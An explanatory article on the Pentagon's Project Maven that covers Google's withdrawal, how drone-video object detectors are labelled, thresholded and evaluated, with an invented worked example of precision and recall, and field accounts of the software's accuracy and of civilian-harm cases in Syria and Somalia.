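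More than 4,000 Google employees signed a protest letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They feared that Google would lose the public's trust, and argued that it couldn't hand moral responsibility for its technology to others. Several employees resigned.

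Managers also played down the money, telling staff that the contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that the company hoped the work would bring in $250 million a year. VentureBeat (2018) added that, according to the emails, Google had competed with Amazon for the work and that the contract was "directly related" to a cloud-computing deal worth billions.

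On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google then published principles for its use of AI, including a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

Google's description of the software as "non-offensive" may have been accurate, but it left out what the military might do with the results. A program that marks a truck for a person to review is not a weapon, but the description means little if that person passes the truck's location to somebody who fires a missile, a step Google did not control.

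Manson told Hendrix that the critics had "well-founded concerns". Besides sorting video, the team was already trying to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles. The project later became a targeting system, so the employees were right about where the programme was heading. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, but none of this shows that they helped to choose anyone who was killed.

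In a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes, a member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in the 2021 Kabul strike would have survived if the protest had not delayed the project. The facts of the strike don't support this claim well. The military had followed an aid worker's car after mistaking him for a bomber, and software that detects people and vehicles could not have identified him. At most, the software might have flagged the child who appeared just before the launch, in time for somebody to stop the strike.

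Google's software remained in use on the project after the company withdrew. According to Manson and Kraus, a small company called Xnor.ai kept the algorithms running until early 2020, when Apple bought it and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied algorithms, and Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir for the map display he had wanted from Google.

Google never renounced defence work in general, as The Intercept (2019) noted. It dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Fortune (2026) reported. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time the company's leaders did not back down.

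## How the filter sorts footage

Project Maven's first software was a detector, a trained computer-vision model that marks objects such as people or vehicles in video frames and gives each a confidence score. Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware, according to the Department of Defense. That is too little code to describe what a truck looks like, so a detector's results depend mostly on the pictures people train it on, the labels they attach to those pictures, and the score they require before the software alerts an analyst.

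### Choosing the objects

The project's managers began with 38 classes of object, chosen largely for the war against ISIS. This kind of detector can only mark things that belong to one of its classes. If the list includes trucks but not handcarts, the software will at best mark a man pushing a handcart full of explosives as a person.

Somebody also has to decide where one class ends and the next begins. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) lists the ten classes in VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs from 14 Chinese cities that researchers often use to test detectors. Cars, vans and trucks are separate classes, and so are three-wheelers with and without an awning. Someone standing or walking counts as a "pedestrian", while anyone in another posture counts as "people". These distinctions suit research on city traffic,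 but an intelligence analyst might care more about whether a pickup has a gun on the back.

Narrow classes give an analyst more information, but labellers must find enough examples of each, and the objects must cover enough pixels for the detector to tell them apart. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) notes that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson, who argues for much wider use of computer vision, used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which later took over Project Maven.

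### Labelling the frames

Before labelling could start, analysts and engineers had to sort through and clean up archived video. Cukor called this work "inherently governmental", though a commercial company also supplied labelling services. Labellers then marked the objects in each frame, typically by drawing a box around each one and giving it a class.

Allen reports that by December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Panev, Jeon and colleagues cite an estimate of 26 seconds to draw one box in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026). At that speed, one person would need about 27 working weeks to label 150,000 images with a single object in each. Many aerial images contain far more objects. Those in VisDrone average about 40, which would take about 17 minutes per image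 to label.

Some of Maven's labellers weren't told that they were working for Google or the military. In October 2017, according to The Intercept (2019), Google sent wide-area images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that pays people online for small tasks. Engineers improved the instructions over the following month. Keeping the client secret is common in the industry, but a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task has little reason to ask about a strange object that the instructions leave out.

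Training normally treats everything outside the boxes labellers draw as background. If a labeller overlooks a truck, the picture trains the network to leave similar trucks unmarked, which does more damage than having one fewer example.

Software can speed up labelling by proposing boxes that a person accepts or rejects in about a second each. Panev and colleagues combined the proposals of two general-purpose AI models released by 2025. Reviewers accepted between 48 and 69 percent of the boxes, depending on the set of images, so the models needed checking, though newer ones may do better. A reviewer who can only accept or reject boxes also can't add a vehicle that both models missed, so it stays in the training set as background.

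The military still needs people to label data. In September 2025 NGA awarded the company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. NGA called the contract its largest labelling effort to date and said Maven's algorithms rely heavily on labelled data.

### Training the detector

Engineers train the network on most of the labelled images and hold some back to test it. They choose the network's design, decide when to stop training and pick the version to release.

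Comparing rival algorithms, as the Maven team did with its four start-ups, requires test images that differ enough from the training images. Neighbouring frames of drone video are a thirtieth of a second apart and almost identical. If one is used for training and the next for testing, the detector will score highly on a picture nearly the same as one it was trained on. Engineers can avoid this by holding back whole flights for testing, or better still whole regions.

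A network can also pick up accidental patterns. If nearly every truck in the training set is on a road, the network may rely partly on the road and miss a truck under trees. Allen writes that training sets must be large to cover different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. Pierson writes that pictures without the object often matter as much as pictures with it. Without pictures of sheds and boulders, for example, a detector may mark them as trucks. An enemy with access to the training data could also tamper with it, a danger Allen calls "poisoning".

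### Scores, boxes and alerts

The detector produces many candidate boxes for each frame, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The scores follow from the training, so nobody makes a decision at this stage. In many detectors, a clean-up step then deletes any box that heavily overlaps a higher-scoring one, since both probably mark the same object. This sometimes deletes the box around one of two trucks parked side by side.

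The software then applies the threshold, the score above which it shows a detection to a person. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen shows a box that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49. The score can be read as a probability only if engineers have adjusted the scores to match labelled footage, so that 80 percent of the boxes that score 0.8 contain a truck, for example. That adjustment may not hold for footage from another region.

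Engineers usually choose a threshold by trying several on test images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, tried five, from 0.3 to 0.7, when they used a detector to label cars in computer-generated aerial pictures. Lower thresholds mislabeled more objects as cars, and higher ones missed more cars. The best threshold varied between datasets with no consistent pattern. Pierson reports that military users have "limited doctrine", or official guidance, for handling confidence scores.

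Maven's first version drew boxes on the video and tracked the objects inside them. The team also connected it to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that displayed each object's position on a map, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

An analyst who watches the whole video can notice a truck that the software failed to draw a box around. If the software sends only flagged clips, the analyst never sees that truck. A missed detection therefore does more harm when analysts rely on alerts instead of watching all the footage.

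### From a truck to a threat

A farmer and a bomber may drive the same model of pickup, and a detector that labels both vehicles as trucks is correct. Whether either is a threat depends on who is driving, where they came from and what they intend to do, and little of that is visible in a video frame.

Cordova and colleagues distinguish between objects of interest, activities of interest, and the relationships between them. To get from objects to activities, engineers can add a rule, such as one that raises an alert whenever a truck stops beside a road at night for more than two minutes. The rule would catch some people planting bombs, but it would also flag drivers changing a tyre and miss a bomber who came on foot. Whoever writes the rule makes part of the analyst's judgment in advance, and the software applies it to every truck.

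According to AIwire's *Algorithms at War*, Shanahan wanted machines to extract the objects and leave the thinking to people. This works if the objects lead analysts to the right clips. Sometimes they won't. For example, an unexpectedly empty market may matter to an analyst, but a detector has nothing there to mark.

A supplier's accuracy figure for trucks is a poor measure of how many important events the software will catch. A detector could mark 95 percent of trucks and still flag few of the clips that matter, if most of those clips show people walking.

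### Measuring the errors

Suppose that the software flags some clips for an analyst and passes over the rest. Each clip then falls into one of four groups:

| | The clip matters | The clip doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN), or miss | True negative (TN) |

Three measures follow from these counts:

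- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of the clips that matter that the software flags.
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of flagged clips that matter.
- False-alarm rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of the clips that don't matter that the software flags anyway.

Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but they divide by different totals. So a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still send an analyst mostly false alarms.

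### An invented hour of video

All the numbers in this example are invented. An hour of video from one drone contains 720 clips of five seconds each, and four of them matter. The software has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, an hour then works out as follows:

- Relevant clips flagged: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6
- False alarms: 0.05 × 716 = 35.8
- Clips for the analyst to view: 3.6 + 35.8 = 39.4, or about 3.3 minutes of video
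- Precision: 3.6 ÷ 39.4 = 9 percent
- Relevant clips missed: 4 − 3.6 = 0.4

The filter spares the analyst almost 57 minutes of every hour of video, but it also hides one relevant clip every two and a half hours. At that rate, 100 feeds running around the clock produce 2,400 hours of video a day, and analysts miss 960 relevant clips.

Lowering the threshold lets weaker detections through. Suppose that recall rises to 98 percent and the false-alarm rate to 20 percent:

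| Invented example | Viewing per hour of video | Share of viewed clips that matter | Viewing per day, 100 feeds | Relevant clips unseen per day, 100 feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 3.3 minutes | 9% | 131 hours | 960 |
| Lower threshold | 12.3 minutes | 2.7% | 490 hours | 192 |
| No filter | 60 minutes | 0.6% | 2,400 hours | 0 |

With a lower threshold, analysts miss fewer events but spend more time finding each additional one. At the higher threshold, they find a relevant clip for every 55 seconds of viewing. Lowering the threshold lets them find 768 more relevant clips a day, each taking 28 minutes of viewing. To find the last 192, they would have to watch all the remaining footage, which would take about ten hours per relevant clip.

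The viewing times are also minimums, since five seconds of video is rarely enough to understand what happened. If an analyst spent 30 seconds on each flag to see what came before and after, the higher threshold would take about 20 minutes per hour of video. The lower one would take about 74 minutes, longer than watching the whole hour. Some flags would probably be next to each other and share the same context, so the real figure might be lower, but a filter that flags too much can easily save no time.

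The zero in the last row is correct only if people overlook nothing, and research on human watchers shows that they do miss things. People also make mistakes with flagged clips. If analysts wrongly dismiss one relevant flag in ten, recall falls from 90 percent for the software alone to 81 percent for the whole process.

Engineers often combine precision and recall into a single number called the F1 score, which *Attention from Above* (2026), a paper on finding objects from drones, defines like this:

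F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 17 percent with the higher threshold and 5 percent with the lower one, so an engineer using F1 would choose the higher threshold. Fang and colleagues used F1 to set some of their thresholds, which is reasonable for labelling parked cars. But F1 doesn't account for how much harm a missed clip could do. A unit expecting an ambush might spend 28 minutes of an analyst's time to find one more relevant clip, while someone counting traffic would not. Whoever sets the threshold makes that choice for them, and may not be the analyst who views the clips or the commander whose soldiers are at risk.

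### Why most flags are false

Even with the higher threshold, ten out of eleven flags in the example are false because relevant clips are rare. There are 179 irrelevant clips for every relevant one, so 5 percent of the irrelevant clips is many more clips than 90 percent of the relevant ones.

If *b* is the share of all clips that matter, then:

Precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

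With the same detector and threshold, precision would be 67 percent if one clip in ten mattered. If only one clip in ten hours of video mattered, precision would fall to about a quarter of 1 percent, or one correct flag in 400. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same recall and false-alarm rate in both cases.

In the example, four of the 720 clips are relevant, or 0.56 percent. Fang and colleagues found a similar share in real imagery when they cut aerial photographs of Utah into squares 14 metres across. Of the 270,557 squares in their test set, 1,510 contained a small vehicle, which is also 0.56 percent. Vehicles should turn up more often in drone video because crews point their cameras at places that interest them, but most vehicles don't matter to an analyst.

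A watch floor may find false alarms per hour more useful than a percentage. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent comes to about 36 an hour, three times what DARPA allowed VIRAT's developers on live video in their first phase. The rate would have to fall to about 0.5 percent for half the flags to be real at the same recall.

But even a list of mostly false flags can make analysts' work easier. In the experiments on rare targets, people missed targets far less often when they were more common. The filter raises the share of relevant clips from 0.6 to 9 percent, so analysts may recognise more of the ones they see. The lower threshold removes much of this benefit.

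### Where detectors fail

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as average precision. They move the threshold through its whole range, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve, so a perfect detector scores 100 percent. The number is good for comparing detectors on the same test, but it doesn't measure how many trucks a detector will miss at the threshold an analyst uses. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the test pictures differ and some tests require a box to fit the object more closely.

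Recent results show that aerial video is still difficult. Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, collected published tests that compared the same methods under easier and harder conditions, such as low and high altitude. Accuracy fell in 315 of 318 comparisons that they classed as moving to harder conditions. Some of the changes were very large:

| Change in conditions | Median share of detection accuracy that remained |
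|---|---|
| Low to high altitude | 27% |
| Side view to view from directly above | 37% |
| Normal-sized to extremely small objects | 34% |
| Day to night | 125% |

The results for altitude, viewing angle and night all come from one dataset of drone video, and the improvement at night probably reflects what the drones happened to film after dark. Tracking an object from frame to frame was harder at night on the same dataset. In another dataset, filmed over water, detectors did best from the highest altitudes. The studies go back to 2016, so today's detectors should score higher, but height and small objects are still a problem for them.

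Objects in drone footage are also usually small. In VisDrone, 54 percent of the objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and about one in 20 is smaller than 8 by 8. In the 2,140 drone videos used in *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026), the average object fills 0.24 percent of the picture, or about 70 by 70 pixels in high-definition video. But many detectors shrink each frame before processing it, and at a width of 640 pixels the same object would be about 23 by 23.

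*LiG-DETR* (2026) describes a detector designed to preserve such detail. Its developers tested it on drone pictures taken in sunny, dusky, foggy, night-time and rainy conditions that its training had not covered. Its average precision was the highest of the detectors they compared, but still only 29 percent. It scored 57 percent on large objects and 16.5 percent on small ones.

Detectors trained at ground level do badly from the air. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), two standard detectors lost 30 and 50 percent of their accuracy when researchers moved them from everyday photographs to aerial ones. Fang and colleagues used the Utah pictures to test three detectors that accept a written description of any object, instead of a fixed list. Without local training, these scored between 9 and 18 percent, while ordinary detectors trained on aerial pictures from elsewhere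 scored between 50 and 71 percent.

Infrared footage creates further problems for detectors. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in the sky, a different task that uses similar images. At a low threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed more than half of the drones, even on the kind of footage they had trained on. On one dataset, the share of false flags rose from 3 to 76 percent when the detector had trained on different footage. Thermal cameras also adjust their contrast automatically, and a sudden change could make a detector lose a target and fail to find it again.

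These are research detectors trained on public data. The military has much more footage of the places it cares about, so its own detectors may do considerably better there. But they probably fail in similar ways, because the causes are the same.

### Errors that come in clusters

In the invented example, 10 percent of relevant clips go unseen. In real footage, such misses tend to cluster rather than occur at random. When fog covers a valley for a morning, it weakens every edge in every frame, so a detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next hundred.

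Panev and colleagues measured how well vehicle detectors work in different terrain. They used an image generator to make 5,453 aerial pictures of different landscapes, seasons and weather. They trained three types of detector on each of three sets of real photographs, then tested the nine resulting detectors on the generated pictures. All nine did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did worse in industrial ones. Only two had trouble with deserts. The researchers report that these weaknesses closely matched the detectors' weaknesses on real photographs.

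Average recall can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 85 of the 100 feeds in the example cover open country, where the software's recall is 97 percent, and 15 cover towns, where it is 50 percent. Average recall is still about 90 percent, but three-quarters of the misses come from the towns. A commander in one of those towns would see an excellent official figure but rely on software that hides half of the important footage.

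If the detector can't distinguish a grey truck from a grey roof, more footage from the same angle won't necessarily help, because it will show the same picture. A second view from lower down, or a person watching the towns, would help more.

### Corrections and retraining

Analysts who see a wrong box can correct it, and engineers can add the corrected frame to the training set. Government Executive reports that the Maven team did this soon after its software reached the Middle East in December 2017, refining the algorithm six times in about eight days. Shanahan explained that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training video.

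Engineers decide which corrections to use, and officials decide when to release the new version. Pierson complains that approval processes keep software from being updated, and that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. An enemy can change vehicles or camouflage before an update is released. But releasing updates quickly is also risky, because a version that works better in one place may work worse in another.

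The choice of new pictures makes a large difference. When Panev and colleagues added a small set of photographs from the kinds of scene where a detector was weak, accuracy rose in eight of nine cases, by up to 13 percentage points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures made two of the three types of detector worse in most scenes. The researchers measured the gains mainly on generated pictures, so the improvement on real drone video could be smaller.

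A detector can be adapted to a new region without people drawing boxes around the vehicles there. Fang and colleagues adapted detectors to Utah after training them on pictures from New Zealand or from a mixed international collection. People still had to mark whether each Utah training picture contained a vehicle, but not where it was. An image generator then produced artificial Utah scenes, which software labelled automatically. After retraining on these scenes, the detectors scored between 67 and 76 percent, which was better than before but still far from perfect.

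Good results in familiar conditions are a poor guide to results elsewhere. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that detects landmines on the ground, every detector lost accuracy when conditions changed. Some lost far more than others, so the detector that scores highest in a familiar place may not be the best choice for a new one.

### The misses nobody sees

Corrections from analysts are also one-sided, because an analyst who views only flagged clips can report false alarms but not misses. If engineers retrain the software mainly on dismissed flags, it may learn to flag less. Analysts will then see fewer false alarms and may reasonably conclude that the software has improved, even if it now misses more.

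In the invented example, false alarms are much easier to find than misses. With the higher threshold, an analyst sees a false alarm about every five and a half seconds of viewing. To find a single miss, the analyst would have to search the unflagged clips, where one in 1,700 matters, for an average of 2.4 hours, assuming that the analyst stays alert and recognises the clip.

Checking a random 1 percent of the unflagged video from 100 feeds would take about 23 hours of viewing a day and turn up nine or ten misses. Over a week or two, the checks would show whether overall recall was anywhere near 90 percent. Finding out whether recall had fallen sharply in one foggy valley would take much longer, unless supervisors took more of the sample from there.

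Engineers can measure recall with less work on test video in which people have already marked everything important. But the result applies only to the places and weather in that video, and to the things its labellers noticed. Inserting staged clips into live feeds could test both the software and the analysts, but only on events that people thought to stage.

Otherwise, analysts learn of a miss only if it has consequences. After a roadside bomb explodes, they may go back to the video and find that the software never flagged the man who buried it. If the software misses a courier who delivers a message and drives home, probably no one will ever review the footage.

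## What happened when the software was fielded

The Maven team met its deadline. In December 2017, eight months after Work signed the memo, its software began marking objects in drone video from the Middle East and Somalia. In the Middle East it ran on footage from the ScanEagle drone, Trajectory reported. In Somalia, special operations forces received it at Baledogle airbase, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes.

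The operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes in a line of her book that Kraus quotes. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings.

Some of these errors may stem from the models' origins. Manson told NPR, in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, that the models could at first recognise wedding cakes, bridal veils and grooms' suits, and that the team adapted them for the battlefield. A model that began with pictures of ordinary American life might well mistake a cloud for a school bus. But unfamiliar terrain can't fully explain the errors in Somalia, because Shabibi reports that the team first trained its models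 on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. She writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. That was presumably true for the Pentagon, which faced less scrutiny in Somalia, but a mistaken strike is just as dangerous to the people under it. Manson told NPR that the team did first run the algorithms over operations at forward bases without feeding the results into those operations.

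General Richard Clarke, who then headed US Special Operations Command, and Richard Shultz of Tufts University give a more favorable account in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They write that the first users, from a naval special warfare group, were not immediately impressed but could see the software's potential. The command had a stake in the project, since Clarke's predecessor had told deployed units to "experiment relentlessly" with such technology. The two accounts may describe different teams. Still, an operator's decision to unplug a tool his commander favors is fairly clear evidence that he didn't find it useful.

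The Maven team responded by sending skilled drone analysts to win the operators over. With help from a contractor, the operators in Somalia found that the software was sometimes useful for spotting people and vehicles. In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms were also processing text, photographs, security-camera footage and video from blimps. Many potential users were still reluctant, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how much people relied on the software.

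### Retraining by post

The team called its method "field to learn". Software engineers went to the bases, listened to complaints and changed the software on the spot. In the Middle East, they revised it six times in about eight days, as Shanahan described. But Clarke and Shultz report that at the remote bases, early attempts to retrain the algorithms from users' comments went badly and the software didn't fit well into existing systems.

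New training footage was especially slow to arrive. The military kept its video in separate stores at different levels of secrecy, and a system with access to one often couldn't reach another. Maven's engineers therefore bought large hard drives and mailed them to units in the field, which copied their best footage onto the drives and sent them to Tampa, Florida. Staff there loaded the video into one system, picked out the useful parts and moved them to another system for labelling. They then copied the results onto more drives for the laboratory. At any time, 50 or more drives were in transit or waiting to be copied.

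An engineer at a base could probably adjust a threshold overnight. But if the software kept mistaking local rocks for buildings, a proper correction might require sending footage to Tampa and waiting for a new model.

Users also asked for things the first version couldn't do, such as following a marked object and alerting analysts to activity just outside the area they were watching. They asked whether dots on the people around a target could show which were enemies and which noncombatants. The software had trouble even distinguishing men, women and children, so it could not have settled the argument over the passengers' ages in Uruzgan.

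### How accurate it was

Published figures for the software's accuracy range from about 80 percent to less than 10 percent. The lowest come from Manson's book and are repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news site's summary of Shabibi's investigation.

| Footage or users | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle video in the Middle East, after a week | About 80% | Trajectory, citing Defense One |
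| First special operations users | About 50% | Modern War Institute |
| Early detections | Wrong more than half the time | Kraus, on Manson's book |
| First models in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny, on Manson's book |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |

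None of these accounts explains who did the measuring, how much video they used or what threshold they set. "Accuracy" could mean several things. Suppose a video contains 100 trucks, and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around things that aren't trucks. Its recall is 80 percent, but more than half of its boxes are wrong. The best figure in the table and the complaints from Somalia could both be correct, even for the same software.

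The 80 percent figure deserves particular caution because the team had just spent a week adjusting the algorithm to video from one kind of drone in one region, and may have tested it on very similar scenes.

The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is more informative, since it presumably comes from applying the same measure to the same models. People stood out against the dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. Detectors trained on public data also lose accuracy when the scenery changes, so there is no reason to think the military's extra footage had solved the problem.

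Official results would be better evidence, but the inspector general's 2019 evaluation of the project is classified, and Kraus reports that Project Maven has been exempt for years from journalists' Freedom of Information Act requests. Much of what the public knows about the software's early performance therefore comes from Manson's interviews, and the several accounts based on her book don't independently confirm one another. Manson herself said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that people can't judge whether the military is moving too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

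### The shepherd

A story from a live American raid helped to change users' minds. An algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes. Kraus writes that none of the human screeners had seen this person, while Manson told NPR that the software had found someone hiding "quicker than a human did".

In the other story, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. They called off the strike. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, and it detected the man in less than a second. Manson herself told the story a little differently on the radio. She described a farmer crossing a field whom the United States "was about to target", and didn't mention that the test came afterwards.

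If the test did come afterwards, the analyst saved the shepherd without the software's help. The test shows that software could have given the crew about 39 more seconds, which is a long time when they are about to fire a missile. It also fits what psychologists have found about rare events. An analyst concentrating on a target may not notice someone at the edge of the picture, while a detector checks the edges as thoroughly as the centre. Manson told Bateman about a case in which five people watched one drone feed all day and still missed a lot.

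This is only one clip, and the team probably picked it because the analyst had been slow. A fair comparison would also include clips in which the analyst spotted someone at once and the software never did, and it would count false alarms. Software that marks every tree as a person will also mark a shepherd very quickly, but after a morning of false alarms the crew may have learned to ignore it, while they would be much less likely to ignore an analyst who called out a man in the field.

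One member of the Maven team, who had seen American troops hit by friendly fire in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". The error rates above contradict the second claim, at least for the early software. The first is more plausible if the mistake was a failure to notice people. Manson told NPR that the software could sometimes pick out Marines in a battle quickly enough for commanders to account for them before firing at the enemy. But in the Helmand strike of 2011, the crew had already seen the three figures in the poppy field and needed to know whose side they were on.

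### Analysts' hours and the backlog

Clarke and Shultz cite an estimate that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, collected about 700,000 hours of drone video in 2017. Three years of Maven should have affected analysts' hours or the amount of unexamined footage, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published figures for either.

Clarke was well placed to know of any large saving, but his article with Shultz doesn't report one. They write that Project Maven "has not replaced the analyst" and that it made it easier to move information from the sensor to the commander. Special operations leaders did report a "near-transformative effect", but they were describing a shared map of the battlefield, which isn't evidence that anyone watched less video.

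The software probably did not save analysts much work, because of how units used it. According to Kraus, early users typically added Maven's detections to the programs they already used to view drone footage. Analysts saw the ordinary video with boxes drawn on it. This was safer than showing them only flagged clips, but they still had to watch the footage, and checking false boxes added work.

To save many hours, a unit would have had to leave some feeds to the software and call an analyst only when it raised an alert. Few commanders would have done that with troops on the ground and half the detections wrong. The software might have been more help with feeds that nobody was watching, such as the tactical drone video that Kendall saw in Baghdad. Even a poor detector would have been an improvement there, though it would have increased the amount of footage examined rather than saved hours.

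In 2021, RAND found that Air Force analysts were still too busy with routine tasks. This is weak evidence against Maven, because the Air Force's ground stations were not among its first users, but it does suggest that the overload continued where most of the analysts worked. The project had started without measuring how analysts spent their time, so even an insider would have struggled to calculate how much time the software saved.

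### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special operations forces flew by helicopter to the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Their target was Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, who blew himself up during the raid. A few hundred metres away, an American aircraft fired on a van with three men inside. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. His left hand was badly injured.

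Barakat says that the three had been working at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route, unaware that a raid was under way. The Pentagon classed the men as enemy combatants. NPR sued for the military's report on the strike and used it to reconstruct the final minute in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023).

At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had engaged other people moments before. It turned onto the road to Baghdadi's compound, with American troops about 344 metres ahead. Troops watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept moving. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit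 road. When the men got out and ran, the aircraft fired at them again.

The military had fired two earlier volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends had not seen them. The military's report concluded that the men were a threat because they had ignored the warning fire. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent".

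The rest of the military's case weakened. Officials first said that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that nobody had. A pilot thought a second explosion showed there were weapons on board, but investigators couldn't establish what had exploded, and there is no sign that they visited the site. An analyst who worked on the report recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were combatants. Central Command later told NPR that it could find no record of such an annex.

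The military also never contacted Barakat. A New York charity that helps victims of military strikes has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the raid. The receipts don't prove who the other two men were, but the military has offered no comparable evidence for its account. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, notes that the 14-page assessment still concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had found the allegations "not credible". The Pentagon then opened a second review but, according to Shabibi, never released the results.

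Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, with Manson's book. According to Shabibi's account of it, most of the American surveillance that night was aimed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

Shabibi takes this vehicle to be Barakat's van. That is probably right, since the van was on the road to the compound and the aircraft destroyed it, but American forces had just engaged other people at the same junction. NPR's account of the heavily redacted report doesn't mention any software.

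If it was the van, the detector correctly drew attention to a vehicle on the road that people had overlooked, and a test of the software would have counted this as a success. The detection gave the commander more evidence, but it could not show who was inside or where they had come from. He had perhaps a minute to find that out and judge the evidence.

The men might still have died if the software had missed them. The van was heading towards the troops, who might have noticed it only at closer range and fired with even less warning. An earlier alert might have helped most, by giving the troops time to block the road.

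In the shepherd's case, the crew already had a target and treated the newcomer as a bystander, so noticing him stopped the strike. At Barisha, soldiers treated the newcomer as a threat during a raid. Better detection can save civilians or endanger them, depending on what people assume about anyone they don't recognise.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In an investigation published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi looked for an effect on civilians across a whole campaign. He used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

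| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concluded that there was no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He didn't claim that Maven had caused the increase, and named other likely causes.

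Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent strikes and 19 from deadlier ones. The estimate of 19 is less certain because few strikes harmed civilians. Based on the proportions in the table, there were about nine such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so the rise in their share of all strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance.

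The records may not be fully comparable either. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a change of organisation, and possibly of methods, partway through the second period could have affected the count. The same page estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia in almost 19 years, counting only reports that Airwars rates as fair or that the military has confirmed. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in just four years, so his count seems to include reports that Airwars considers weaker.

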